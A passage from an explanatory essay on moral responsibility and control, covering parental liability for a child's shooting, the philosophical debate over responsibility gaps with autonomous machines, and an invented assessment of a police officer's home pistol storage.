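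The prosecution's case is largely about control of the gun, while the parents' defence is largely about control of their son. Parents who don't know about a child's plan cannot talk him out of it, but they can still lock up a pistol, because a lock works even if nobody predicts who will try to open it. The son's secrecy is therefore a better answer to the charge that they neglected him than to the charge that they left a gun within his reach. It still matters to both, because leaving a gun unlocked is not ordinarily manslaughter, and how serious the negligence was depends on what a reasonable parent would have foreseen.

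The parents had no control over the pistol when their son fired it. The juries held them responsible for failing to use the control they had earlier. The son pleaded guilty to 24 charges, including murder and terrorism, and is serving life without parole, but his guilt did not clear either parent of responsibility for their own part.

### When nobody seems responsible

Philosophers commonly hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had enough control over it and enough knowledge of it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes the worry that with some AI systems nobody meets either condition. This would create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is responsible. Nyholm mentions the first pedestrian killed by an experimental self-driving car, in 2018. The car had a safety driver, but she seems not to have had enough control to prevent the collision.

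*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign to people and how much strong intuitions suggest that someone should bear. On this definition, governments and companies can produce gaps even without advanced technology.

Several writers deny that machines create responsibility gaps. Miller argues that commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for any unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Kiener thinks the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to the machines.

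*The risks of autonomous machines* holds that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame or the blame falls indirectly on people such as engineers, manufacturers or regulators. Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer and kills someone. If its makers tested it honestly and the commander chose a quiet area at night, the death may be a blameless accident. If the makers concealed a high error rate, they are to blame, even though they were far away. The more important question is whether the weapon was safe enough to use. A machine that poses more risk than is morally acceptable has what the paper calls a *control gap*. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes such a gap as a mismatch between the control an agent has over what happens and the control that morality requires it to have, or at least to imitate.

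In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. If three people have keys to a gun cabinet and one of them leaves it open, there is an epistemic gap when nobody else can tell which of them did it. A lock that recorded each key's use would close that gap. If a six-year-old can reach a key, control is misaligned, and recording who opened the cabinet would not correct that.

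The split is useful to an assessor because the two problems need different fixes, and because a control misalignment can be detected before anyone is hurt. But it may leave out part of the original worry. The bulldozer driver's family may feel that someone must answer for the death even if everyone involved acted well and had the right amount of control. The army could owe them an explanation and compensation even if it was not at fault.

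### A police officer's pistol at home

This invented case illustrates a whole assessment. A police department tells the city council that its officers' pistols are "under control at all times, including at home". The council asks an assessor to check the claim for one officer, who lives with her husband and their 14-year-old son.

The department's sentence does not name a controller. Nobody at headquarters can see into the officer's bedroom, so it must be the officer. The assessor and the department agree on a fuller version: *from the time she gets home until she leaves for work, the officer determines who can use her service pistol, can make it do what she intends, and decides whether and at whom to fire it.*

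The department issued the officer a steel box with a four-digit code that only she is permitted to know. The assessor talks to each member of the family alone. The husband knows the code because the officer gave it to him for emergencies. The son says he doesn't know it. The assessor has the officer take the pistol out of the house, then asks the son to try the box. He opens it on his third attempt, with his own birthday. The husband remembers two evenings in the past month when his wife left her belt, with the pistol in it, over a kitchen chair until bedtime. She can open the box in six seconds in the dark, so she doesn't need to leave the pistol out to reach it quickly. The box would not stop her from harming herself in a crisis, since she knows the code.

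Her training file is better. She scored 92% at her last qualification, in March, but she shot in daylight at stationary targets. Her only low-light session was four years ago. At home, the most likely place for a confrontation is the corridor outside her bedroom. Her son's room is at the far end, behind a thin wall, and she had never considered where a missed shot would go.

To test her decisions, the assessor stages eight night-time entries with actors and a dummy pistol. Four of the people who come in are harmless, including a neighbour with a spare key. She fires at none of these four, and turns on a light to identify one before deciding. This suggests that she responds to reasons. But four trials without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level, and she knew it was an exercise. Her decisions also matter only while she has the pistol. If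 her son opens the box while she is asleep after a night shift, he decides whether to fire.

The assessor reports that the claim is false. The officer does not control who can use the pistol, because her son can open the box and she sometimes leaves the pistol out. She handles it well on a range, but nobody has shown that she could use it safely in her own corridor at night. She appears to make sound decisions when holding it, though there is little evidence for this.

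The officer could choose a random code, keep it secret and lock the pistol up as soon as she gets home. This would improve her control over access without changing her skill or her decisions, so the new arrangement would dominate the old one. Or she could leave the pistol at the police station overnight. This would keep it even more securely from her son, and from the officer herself in a crisis, but she could no longer decide to use it at home. Neither this arrangement nor the present one dominates the other, so the council has to judge whether her ability to defend herself with the pistol is worth the risk to her family. The assessor recommends changing the code that same day, whatever the council decides.

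Nobody has been hurt, but control is already misaligned, because a 14-year-old can get a loaded pistol and the department has vouched for a safeguard it never checked. If he fired it, he would answer for that choice as far as a boy his age can. His mother would answer for the code and the kitchen chair, and the department for its assurance to the council. After the assessor's report, neither the mother nor the department could claim ignorance. A month later the assessor returns unannounced, checks the kitchen chair, and asks the boy to try the box again.
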